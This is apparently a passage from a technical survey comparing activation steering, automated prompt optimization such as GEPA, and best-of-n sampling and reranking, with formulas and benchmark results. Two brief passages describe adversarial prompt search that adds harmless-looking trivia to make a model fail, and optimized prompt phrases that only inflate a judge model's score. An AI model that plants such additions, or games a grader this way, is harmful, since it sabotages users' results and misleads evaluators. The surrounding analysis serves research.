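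In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated a prompt as a steering method. They ran the same response through a model twice, with and without the instruction that had produced it, and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and barely affected others. With sycophancy, for example, the largest changes came at sentence markers and at points where the text could turn towards or away from flattery. Ordinary steering, by contrast, pushes every token equally. Hu and colleagues similarly found that guidance works best on a minority of uncertain tokens.

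Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a steering method to copy what the prompt does. It adds s·λ(h)·v to each token's activation h, where λ(h) = max(0, a·h + b) and a, b and v are learned, so the amount of steering varies by token. On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, the method applied at every layer scored 0.871 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. For Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting.

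Varying the strength by token explains only part of this gain. Constant vectors trained in the same way at every layer already scored 0.783 and 1.053, and with a single layer on the larger model, constant and token-specific steering scored almost the same, at 0.903 and 0.900. Most of the improvement over the difference of means on AxBench therefore seems to come from training the vectors to imitate a prompted model. Token-specific strength mattered more for personality traits, where it raised the average trait score of single-layer steering on Llama-3.1-8B from 50 to 75 at the same coherence as prompting. The prompt itself scored 96.

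Prompting still worked clearly better than steering on some formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them when prompted and at most 72% when steered. Some of these instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector for each type of instruction cannot convey. Adding single-layer steering to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 86% to 93%.

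### Removing what the vector picked up by accident

In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues tackled the unwanted content of the difference of means. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, starts from examples of many concepts and measures how far the target concept's mean lies from the average of all the concept means. Call this displacement δ. For each concept c, the matrix S_c records how widely its examples spread around that common average, and in which directions. The method then computes

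A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts),

takes the k leading eigenvectors of A, and keeps only the part of δ that lies in the space they span. These are directions in which the target's examples spread out more than those of the other concepts do, with r setting how heavily the others count. Anything that varies just as much in the other concepts, such as subject matter, tends to drop out.

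A small experiment on ten concepts tested this by drawing about 90% of the examples from a single topic. Without the projection, this skew lowered the AxBench score from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the score on skewed examples was 0.543, 12% lower than with balanced examples.

The method beat six other steering methods in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench its lead over the best of them was 48% to 70%. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

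| Method | AxBench (0 to 2) | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

Prompting still led on AxBench for all three models, and the new method led on the other benchmarks. Its wins over prompting deserve some caution because the prompt was only one short instruction. On TruthfulQA, which rewards answers that are both true and informative, Gemma scored lower with that prompt than with no intervention. Even the simple difference of means beat prompting on three of the four benchmarks. Xenos and colleagues also tuned the steering separately for each concept and chose the final strength that scored best. On Qwen3-8B, the new method led prompting on personality by only 86.3 to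 85.8.

In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the new method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. The prompted model stayed fluent but drifted from the concept, while the steered model kept to the concept but became less fluent. The test covered only five concepts, so the gap could easily be different for other concepts.

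### Why strong steering damages the text

Rescaling is one reason that strong steering can weaken the prompt's influence. Suppose that the steering vector is perpendicular to an activation and the program rescales their sum to a fixed length. If the two are equally long, the original activation's part shrinks to 71% of its former size. If the steering vector is four times as long, that part shrinks to 24%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength grows without bound, the output stops depending on the prompt. At a strength of 200, models steered towards joy gave high probability to words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the context.

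Damage starts at much lower strengths. In AxBench, raising the strength steadily made answers less relevant for every steering method, and at earlier layers it eventually reduced the presence of the concept too. In April 2026, Herbster and colleagues reported that adding a fixed vector to Llama-3.3-70B, at the strengths they chose, also reduced general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. The judge's coherence rating fell only from 94 to 89 for honesty and from 88 to 87 for compassion, but they had picked settings that kept coherence high, so it could not have fallen far.

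At higher strengths, compassion steering pushed MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The program cut replies off at 1,024 tokens, so many of them probably no longer ended on their own. Qwen3.6-27B also lost coherence at high strength, but its replies didn't grow in this way.

### Steering only where it is needed

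A fixed vector also pushes tokens that need no correction. Herbster and colleagues' alternatives first measure how far each token's activation already lies along the steering direction, which gives a number ρ. If ρ is above a threshold m, learned from the contrasting examples, they leave the token alone. Below it, one method moves the token to a set target value. The other, mirror steering, adds 2s(m − ρ) along the direction, so that a token just under the threshold hardly moves and a distant one moves a lot. On Llama-3.3-70B the results were:

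| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Move to a target value | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

For both traits, the more a method improved the trait, the more it lowered MMLU accuracy. Some of the advantage of mirror steering may therefore come from steering less. The compassion results on Qwen3.6-27B are better evidence for the selective methods. They raised compassion to 77 and 78, compared with 71 for the fixed vector, and also preserved general ability better.

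Moving tokens to a target value gave a poor MMLU result because the threshold was wrong. On Llama, the activations of neutral text such as exam questions lay around or below the honesty threshold, so the method steered text that had nothing to do with honesty. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a safeguard that could help. It reduces the steering strength when activations already match the desired behaviour, and also as the prompt becomes less similar to the contrasting examples used to derive the steering direction. It switches steering off for prompts unlike any in a reference set.

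Steering for a shorter time can also help. Zhu and Zhu applied existing vectors only to a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes to that token alone. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation and did less harm to general ability. It also worked when the target was the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning, well after the steering had stopped.

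## Prompt optimization: searching for instructions that move the distribution

Prompting beat most of the steering methods on AxBench, and nobody had searched very hard for those prompts. Prompt optimization does the searching automatically.

With an instruction in front of the input, a language model draws its output from

p0(y | prompt, input).

Wahi defines the base distribution as the model's output distribution under a fixed starting prompt. Replacing that prompt changes the distribution for every input without changing the weights. The optimizer looks for the prompt with the highest proxy score r, averaged over inputs and the outputs the model samples for them. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the optimizer proposes a few edits, runs the edited prompts on training cases, scores the outputs, keeps the better prompts and repeats.

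### How GEPA searches

Most 2026 papers on prompt optimization compare their methods with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), an optimizer that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). It improves systems that call a model several times, with a different prompt for each call. A *rollout* is one run of the whole system on one case, including the scoring.

1. The program scores the starting prompts on a validation set and puts them in a pool of candidates.
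2. It picks a candidate from the pool and one of that candidate's prompts to revise.
3. It runs the candidate on three training cases and records the intermediate text, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
4. A language model reads these records alongside the current prompt, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version. This is the *reflection* step.
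5. The program reruns the same three cases. If the score improves, it adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.
6. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

One of the test systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. Its starting prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version instructs it to write a query that finds what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

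In step 2, always picking the candidate with the best average can limit the search to variations of one idea. GEPA instead drops any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every validation case and better on some. It then picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with probability proportional to the number of cases on which that candidate is best. Suppose prompt A solves cases 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only case 4, and prompt C solves cases 1 and 2. A dominates C, so C drops out. The search then revises A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, although B has the worst average. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule gave an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always revising the best candidate and 48.8 for the starting prompts.

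### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and changes the model's weights to make the better ones likelier. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. These are the test scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
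| IFBench (precise formatting constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 35x fewer rollouts", comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Nobody could have known then that it was the best, and the search continued to 3,593 rollouts. Counting all rollouts, GEPA used about six times fewer on average, and most of those it used were for validation.

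This is good evidence that prompt search can do more than reinforcement learning with a few thousand rollouts, but weaker evidence about larger budgets, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent GRPO work uses up to hundreds of thousands. GEPA also had more information to learn from. On HotpotQA, its reflection model could read which documents were still missing, while GRPO received only a number. Wahi therefore suggests distinguishing three explanations when prompting and reinforcement learning give different results: how efficiently each method searches, how much information its feedback contains, and which behaviours it can reach.

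### Simpler rivals

In 2026, several groups tested whether prompt search needs a pool of candidates. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) keep a single prompt, which a teacher model repeatedly revises after reading rollout results. They report that this method matches or beats GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grows with stronger teachers. GRPO still did better on some game tasks.

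Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed even the revision step. A model sees a few random training examples and writes a prompt, and the program scores each prompt on validation cases and keeps the best. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this averaged 61.14 on GEPA's six benchmarks, the same as GEPA, using 1,761 rollouts instead of 3,936. The tie is somewhat coincidental, since GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and nearly 5 on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method led by 5 on HoVer and 4 on PUPA. The HoVer result came from a second run with 7,068 rollouts, after a first run with 620 did badly. With the first run, the simple method's average would have been 59.6.

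In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) built ReAPO, an agent that repeatedly revises a single set of prompts, reading up to 15 of the worst failures before each revision. With GPT-4.1 Mini as both the optimizer and the model being prompted, ReAPO roughly matched GEPA on five of six benchmarks with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts, while GEPA scored higher on the sixth, PUPA. They also reran GEPA's published prompts five times. Agrawal and colleagues had reported that GEPA's prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 49.3 to 59.3, but that prompt averaged less than 50.7 in the reruns. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so a single evaluation can easily make a prompt look much better than it is.

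These results seem to contradict GEPA's own finding that revising only the best candidate works much worse. The most likely explanation is that a better diagnosis of each failure makes up for a narrower search. When Dumitrescu and colleagues gave ReAPO only the overall score, its HotpotQA result fell from 68.5 to 39.3 with GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimizer, but only from 68.2 to 66.8 with GPT-5. They suspect GPT-5 can already write good prompts for public benchmarks. On a private calendar-scheduling task, the same change lowered the result with GPT-5 by 35 points.

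Revising a single prompt repeatedly can still preserve a mistake that a pool of prompts could recover from. On an insurance task, an early ReAPO revision told the agent to give its answer as plain text instead of through the submission tool, so some answers never received a score. Every later revision kept that instruction, and ReAPO finished at 80.2, behind GEPA's 90.3. ReAPO scored higher than GEPA on three of the other four workplace tasks, and neither method improved the remaining one.

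The sharpest disagreement is about HotpotQA, where GEPA originally made its largest gains. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on two recent reasoning models and found no improvement on HotpotQA. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. But the two HotpotQA tests were quite different. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, whereas the original system had to find its own documents, so a prompt could improve how it searched. A strong model that already has the evidence may have almost no *headroom*, their term for the room for improvement through text alone.

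### Selecting a prompt to shift the outputs

Prompt optimization selects among prompts. Once the search ends, the system draws a single output for each new input from the shifted distribution p0(y | best prompt, input), whereas best-of-n draws and scores a new set of answers each time. The compute used for the prompt search is therefore spread over all later inputs, and any mistake in choosing the prompt affects all of them.

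One experiment by Agrawal and colleagues comes close to separating the effect of shifting the distribution from the effect of selecting among samples. They ran GEPA directly on the tasks they wanted to solve, which involved writing fast programs for an AMD chip. GPT-4o's programs originally used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. The full search raised this to 30.52%, and a single prompt from the search, reused on every task, reached 26.85%. One shared prompt therefore achieved most of the gain, but the experiment doesn't show how well that prompt would work on new tasks.

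### Short edits, long edits and KL divergence

A short addition to a prompt can greatly shift a model's output distribution. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmless-looking additions that make a model fail. The resulting prompt still stated the task and the answer format, but it also included three pieces of trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

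That drop alone puts a lower limit on the KL divergence. Sorting outputs into right and wrong discards information, which can never increase the divergence, so it must be at least

0.1 ln(0.1/0.76) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.24) = 0.99 nats.

The real figure is probably much higher, because the original prompt would almost never have produced the placeholder. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that a GEPA prompt for a game-playing model cut the number of distinct games among 200 from 96 to 6.

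Long additions to a prompt can have little effect. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes a search that made a prompt template longer and apparently better. Padding the original template to the same length with inert text worked just as well, so the new instructions had added nothing measurable. On PUPA, Chen's 270-token prompt outscored GEPA's 1,180-token prompt, 94.1 to 90.1.

A limit on prompt length therefore doesn't limit KL divergence. Neither does a limit on the number of edits, since one edit can replace a whole block of text and small edits add up. This matters because only a limit on behaviour comes with a guarantee. Wahi shows that if a score's errors lie within a range of width M, moving the distribution by d nats changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). With errors between −0.2 and 0.2 and a move of 0.02 nats, the change is at most 0.04. A 500-token limit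 doesn't provide a value for d. Estimating d requires output probabilities under both prompts, which many hosted models don't provide. In that case, the practical substitute is to check behaviour on a separate set of inputs.

### What no prompt can reach

No prompt can produce certain distributions. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simple example. An ideal predictor has learned from sequences of coin flips, with each coin's bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A prompt is a run of flips. After h heads and t tails, the predictor's posterior over the bias θ is proportional to θ^h (1 − θ)^t, which has a single peak. No run of flips can therefore produce a posterior that puts weight on both 0.2 and 0.8 but none in between.

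Real models also have limits of this kind. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target distributions for the next token and used gradients to search for prefixes that would produce them. Targets that were nearly certain or nearly uniform were easy to approximate, but many in between were hard, even with "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any words. Most of these targets were random, and distributions produced by a language model were easier to reach, so the result probably overstates the problem for ordinary tasks. In practice, the difficulty of finding a good prompt may limit results well before the model does.

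### Overfitting to the validation cases

Trying many prompts on the same cases makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose that no candidate is really better than the starting prompt. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the apparent gain of the best of k candidates on n validation cases as roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference in score between a candidate and the starting prompt. In one of their runs, another optimizer, SkillOpt, tried 20 edits on 50 mathematics problems with σ = 0.24. Luck alone could then produce a gain of about 8 points. SkillOpt's validation score rose by 6 points, and its accuracy on new problems by 0.4. GEPA tried only 3 candidates on 100 problems, where the formula gives 3.4 points. It gained 6 points on validation, and most of that carried over to the test.

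The formula is only a rough guide. In a run on HotpotQA with Qwen, SkillOpt's validation score rose by almost 16 points while its test score fell by 3. Chen found larger gaps on IFBench, where one prompt scored 96.7 on validation and 51.5 on the test. Small validation sets are part of the reason, but the IFBench test also uses kinds of constraint that don't appear in the training data, so there would be a gap even without overfitting. More searching can lower test scores. When Chen tripled the number of rollouts on LiveBench-Math, they fell even though validation scores rose.

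The remedy is to measure the gain on cases that played no part in choosing the prompt. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* reports an apparent gain of 87% on the same cases used to choose the winning prompt. On 24 new tasks, the gain was 0.027, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Reading and versioning prompts

People can read an optimized prompt but not a steering vector. A reviewer can spot copied test answers or a changed output format, and a team can store each version, compare it with the last one and roll it back. The prompt still needs testing, because the trivia about honey looks harmless and a reviewer may not recognize a phrase whose only effect is to raise the judge model's score.

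A saved prompt also needs a record of the model it was written for. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that hand-written prompts beat a GEPA prompt on some models it wasn't optimized for. The ranking of two optimized prompts can also reverse between models: on PUPA, GEPA's prompt beat ReAPO's 93.0 to 91.4 on GPT-4.1 Mini, but lost 90.5 to 95.9 when Dumitrescu and colleagues ran the same prompts on Qwen3.5-9B. ReAPO's prompt kept the privacy rule separate from the instructions about answer quality, and Qwen followed that rule more reliably than GPT-4.1 Mini did.

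## Best-of-n sampling and reranking

For each input, best-of-n draws n independent samples from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score, breaking ties at random. *Reranking* is the broader term for sorting a model's candidates by a second criterion, which can be almost anything. For a given base distribution, the distribution of best-of-n outputs depends only on n and on how the score ranks the possible outputs.

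### The distribution of the winner

Give every possible output a quantile u, the probability that a single base draw scores no higher. An output at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of draws. If no two outputs share a score and each is individually very unlikely, the quantile of one draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies at or below u only when all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner:

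n u^(n−1).

A single draw's percentile has density 1 everywhere, so the percentile's density under best-of-n is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an output's probability. At n = 4, the factor is 4 at the top, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the tenth percentile.

The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned outputs, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is ∫ n u^(n−1) ln u du from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. Therefore

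KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against one base draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that its selected sample outscores a fresh draw from the base model. This comparison involves n + 1 draws from the base model, each equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n selects from n of them, so its win rate is n/(n + 1).

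### When the formulas are only upper bounds

Many papers have used the KL formula as an exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound for models with finitely many possible outputs. For example, if a model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score prefers 1, best-of-n returns 1 with probability 1 − 2^(−n). Its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

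*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact: there are infinitely many outputs, no two have the same score, and the cumulative distribution of the scores is continuous and strictly increasing. No language model meets these conditions, but many come close. According to Beirami and colleagues, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. δ is tiny for a long free-form answer but large for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the formula is much too high even at n = 20.

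Tied scores also lower the true KL divergence. For the model that is right one time in ten, the formula gives 1.09 nats for best-of-7, about twice the correct 0.56. Papers that plotted reward against the formula therefore made best-of-n look worse than it is.

The win rate of n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound, because a tie counts as half a win. In the example with scores of 0 and 1, the actual win rate never exceeds 75%. When no two outputs share a score, the shortfall is at most (n − 1)δ/2, so it is usually small for long answers. More importantly, the formula applies only when the winner is judged by the same score that was used to pick it. A 99% win rate under a reward model does not mean that people would prefer the winner 99% of the time.

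### How close best-of-n comes to the tilted distribution

Best-of-n also tilts the base distribution, but by the logarithm of the score's quantile u instead of the raw score, with λ = n − 1. This follows from an identity in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026): n u^(n−1) = exp((n − 1) ln u + ln n). Doubling or cubing every score therefore leaves the output distribution of best-of-n unchanged, but would change the result of tilting by the raw score.

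Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when best-of-n exactly matches the ordinary tilt, assuming that no two draws have the same score. The share u of draws that score r or less must be exp(k(r − b)), for some constant k and maximum score b. Then ln u = k(r − b), and best-of-n is the tilt with λ = k(n − 1).

For other score distributions, the size of the difference depends on what we want to raise. Best-of-n is very nearly optimal for raising the win rate. The average quantile of the returned outputs is their win rate, so the optimal tilt uses the quantile u as its score. Best-of-4 reaches an 80% win rate at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, and the optimal tilt reaches it at 0.617. The difference is largest at n = 3, at 0.023 nats, and falls to 0.002 by n = 16.

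Best-of-n sampling can be far from optimal for the average score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilted distribution that has the same average score, 0.239.

| Output's score | Base | Best-of-4 | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 55% |
| 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 24% |
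| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Best-of-4 moves the base distribution twice as far for the same gain. Most of the movement goes to the middle output, which is only slightly better than the worst one, because best-of-n ignores how much better one output is than another. In this example, best-of-n approaches the best possible trade-off between gain and movement only at around n = 50.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution tends to zero as the text grows, if the reward adds up along the text and each token depends only on recent ones. But n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would need about 22,000 (e^10) draws.

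In practice, alternatives to best-of-n also fall short of the exact tilt. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (November 2026) compared best-of-n with a model trained to produce tilted distributions of molecules. At strong tilts, best-of-n gave the better tradeoff between the predicted property and KL divergence, but took n times the compute. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) avoids the repeated sampling by fine-tuning a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, so that one draw is enough. The fine-tuned model came closer to best-of-n than standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did.

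### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

*Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and then picks one at random, choosing output i with probability

exp(λ r(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(λ r(yⱼ)).

At λ = 0, every draw is equally likely to be selected, and the result follows the base distribution. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution converges to the tilted distribution with that λ. The method can therefore use the sizes of the scores, which best-of-n discards.

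The number of draws, n, limits how strong the tilt can be. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats for λ up to about 2 with 16 draws and up to about 6 with 1,000. The limit rises slowly with n because a strong tilt concentrates on outputs that a small sample probably does not contain.

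*Best-of-Poisson*, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, has one setting instead of two. The program draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and runs best-of-n with n = n′ + 1. The winner's quantile is at most u if the one guaranteed draw and all n′ others are, which has probability u × e^(−μ(1−u)). Differentiating gives the density

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u−1)).

Apart from the factor μu + 1, this density is exponential in u, like that of a distribution tilted by the quantile. When the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average score. Best-of-Poisson also allows small adjustments because μ can be any positive number, while the KL divergence of ordinary best-of-n jumps from 0 to 0.19 nats between one draw and two.

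Any continuous score becomes uniform if you replace it with its quantile, but best-of-Poisson is then close to a tilt by quantile rather than by the score itself. In the three-output example, reaching an average score of 0.239 still takes 0.39 nats with best-of-Poisson, compared with 0.42 with best-of-4 and 0.21 with the tilted distribution. The improvement over best-of-n was at most about 0.02 nats to begin with, so the main benefit of best-of-Poisson is finer control.

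Another variant is to keep drawing until an output reaches a set score. If a fraction f of the base model's outputs reach that score, this takes 1/f draws on average. The KL divergence is ln(1/f), and the win rate is 1 − f/2 if no two outputs share a score. With 16 draws on average, the win rate is 97%, compared with 94% for best-of-16, but the KL divergence is also higher, at 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n wins more often. Beirami and colleagues conclude that a threshold is better for raising the score on a fixed compute budget, and best-of-n is better for staying close to the base model.

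### Rankers that judge each output separately

A reward model usually ranks the samples for open-ended questions. Best-of-n only requires it to order the samples for each prompt correctly, so it doesn't matter if all answers to hard questions get low scores. Errors among the top-scoring samples matter most because best-of-n selects the highest-scoring one, and at large n these errors can cause true quality to fall.

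Two theoretical results on best-of-n with an imperfect reward model reach different conclusions, but they are compatible because they measure error and success differently. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by mean squared error and success by expected true reward, and they construct cases in which the loss grows with the square root of n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that reward models mostly learn from comparisons, which show which answer is better but not by how much. They measure error by how often the reward model misranks two draws from the base model, and success by win rate. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is chosen well. For ordinary chat answers, which people can compare but rarely score, Sriraman and Block's measures seem more realistic.

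Unit tests and proof checkers give a pass or a fail, and using them assumes that whatever passes is correct. This is a safe assumption for a formal proof of the right statement, but less so for a program with only a few tests. All passing outputs tie, so best-of-n returns one of them at random, regardless of which proof is clearer or which program is faster.

Ranking samples by the model's own likelihood requires no second model, but it assumes that more probable outputs are better. As n grows, the top-ranked sample approaches the model's single most probable output. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) cites studies showing that model probability does not reliably match human preferences. Total likelihood also favours short outputs, since each additional token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. Ranking by average log-probability per token removes most of that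 bias, but still treats more probable outputs as better.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) ranks samples by how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over every position in the output. This measure uses the whole distribution rather than only the probability of the sampled token. The paper argues that an early mistake lowers the model's confidence in later steps, so a flawed solution gets a lower average even if those steps are sound. The ranking fails when the model is confidently wrong.

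### Rankers that compare the outputs with each other

*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, draws several solutions and returns the most common final answer. It needs no score, but the answers must be short enough to match exactly. It assumes that the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, voting will find the correct answer with enough samples. If one wrong answer instead comes up 35% of the time, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

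The proportion of correct responses doesn't by itself determine how often a vote succeeds. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a vote among nine responses drawn at random from 8 correct and 12 incorrect ones. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the incorrect responses all give the same answer and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that when questions have only two possible answers, majority voting with an unlimited number of samples is right on every question where a single sample is right more than half the time, and wrong on every question where it is right less than half the time. Accuracy over a whole test can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added, a pattern that *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies in detail. Suppose a model is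 right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 67.5% with one vote and 69.9% with five. With more votes, accuracy falls towards 50% because the majority is wrong more and more often on the harder half.

Voting also takes more draws than best-of-n with a good checker. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that if the correct answer is more probable than the next most likely answer by a margin Δ, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² draws, while best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that is roughly 400 draws compared with 20.

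*Weighted voting* counts a draw with score r as exp(λ r) votes instead of one, and the answer with the largest total wins. Faria and Smith explain that this is importance sampling. The weights correct for drawing from the base distribution instead of the tilted one, so the totals estimate how probable each answer is under the tilted distribution. For example, if three draws answer 12 with a score of 0.2 each and one answers 15 with a score of 0.9, then 12 wins by 3.7 votes to 2.5 when λ = 1, but 15 wins by 6.0 to 4.5 when λ = 2. Weighted voting therefore assumes that the differences between scores are meaningful. It also assumes that the draws include enough high-scoring outputs for the estimate to work, because reweighting cannot supply them if the base model rarely produces any.

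*Minimum Bayes risk* decoding extends voting to texts that never match exactly, such as translations and summaries. The program computes each draw's average similarity to all the draws and returns the draw with the highest average. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is majority voting. For open-ended text, Faria and Smith use ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share.

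*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the chosen output as the one at the centre of the sample. The method therefore relies on typical outputs being good and on the similarity measure capturing the differences that matter. ROUGE can rate two translations as almost identical when they differ only by the word "not". Comparing every draw with every other also takes a lot of computation, as *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) notes, because the work grows with the square of the number of draws. A hundred draws require 4,950 comparisons if the measure is symmetric.

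### The coverage limit

If a single draw is correct with probability p, even a perfect ranker cannot beat pass@n, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how much that limit depends on p.

| p per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
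| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is roughly n × p, as long as that product is well below 1. A model that is right one time in a thousand therefore fails more than 90% of the time with 100 samples, however good the ranker. Making correct outputs ten times as likely helps about as much as drawing ten times as many samples.

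In practice nobody knows p, the probability that a single draw is correct. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that p can be extremely small on hard problems, which makes estimates uncertain. If 1,000 draws contain no correct answer, p could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, since a model with p = 0.3% would still fail on all 1,000 about one time in twenty. If p is 0.3%, 10,000 draws would almost certainly include a correct answer, but if p is zero, no number of draws would.

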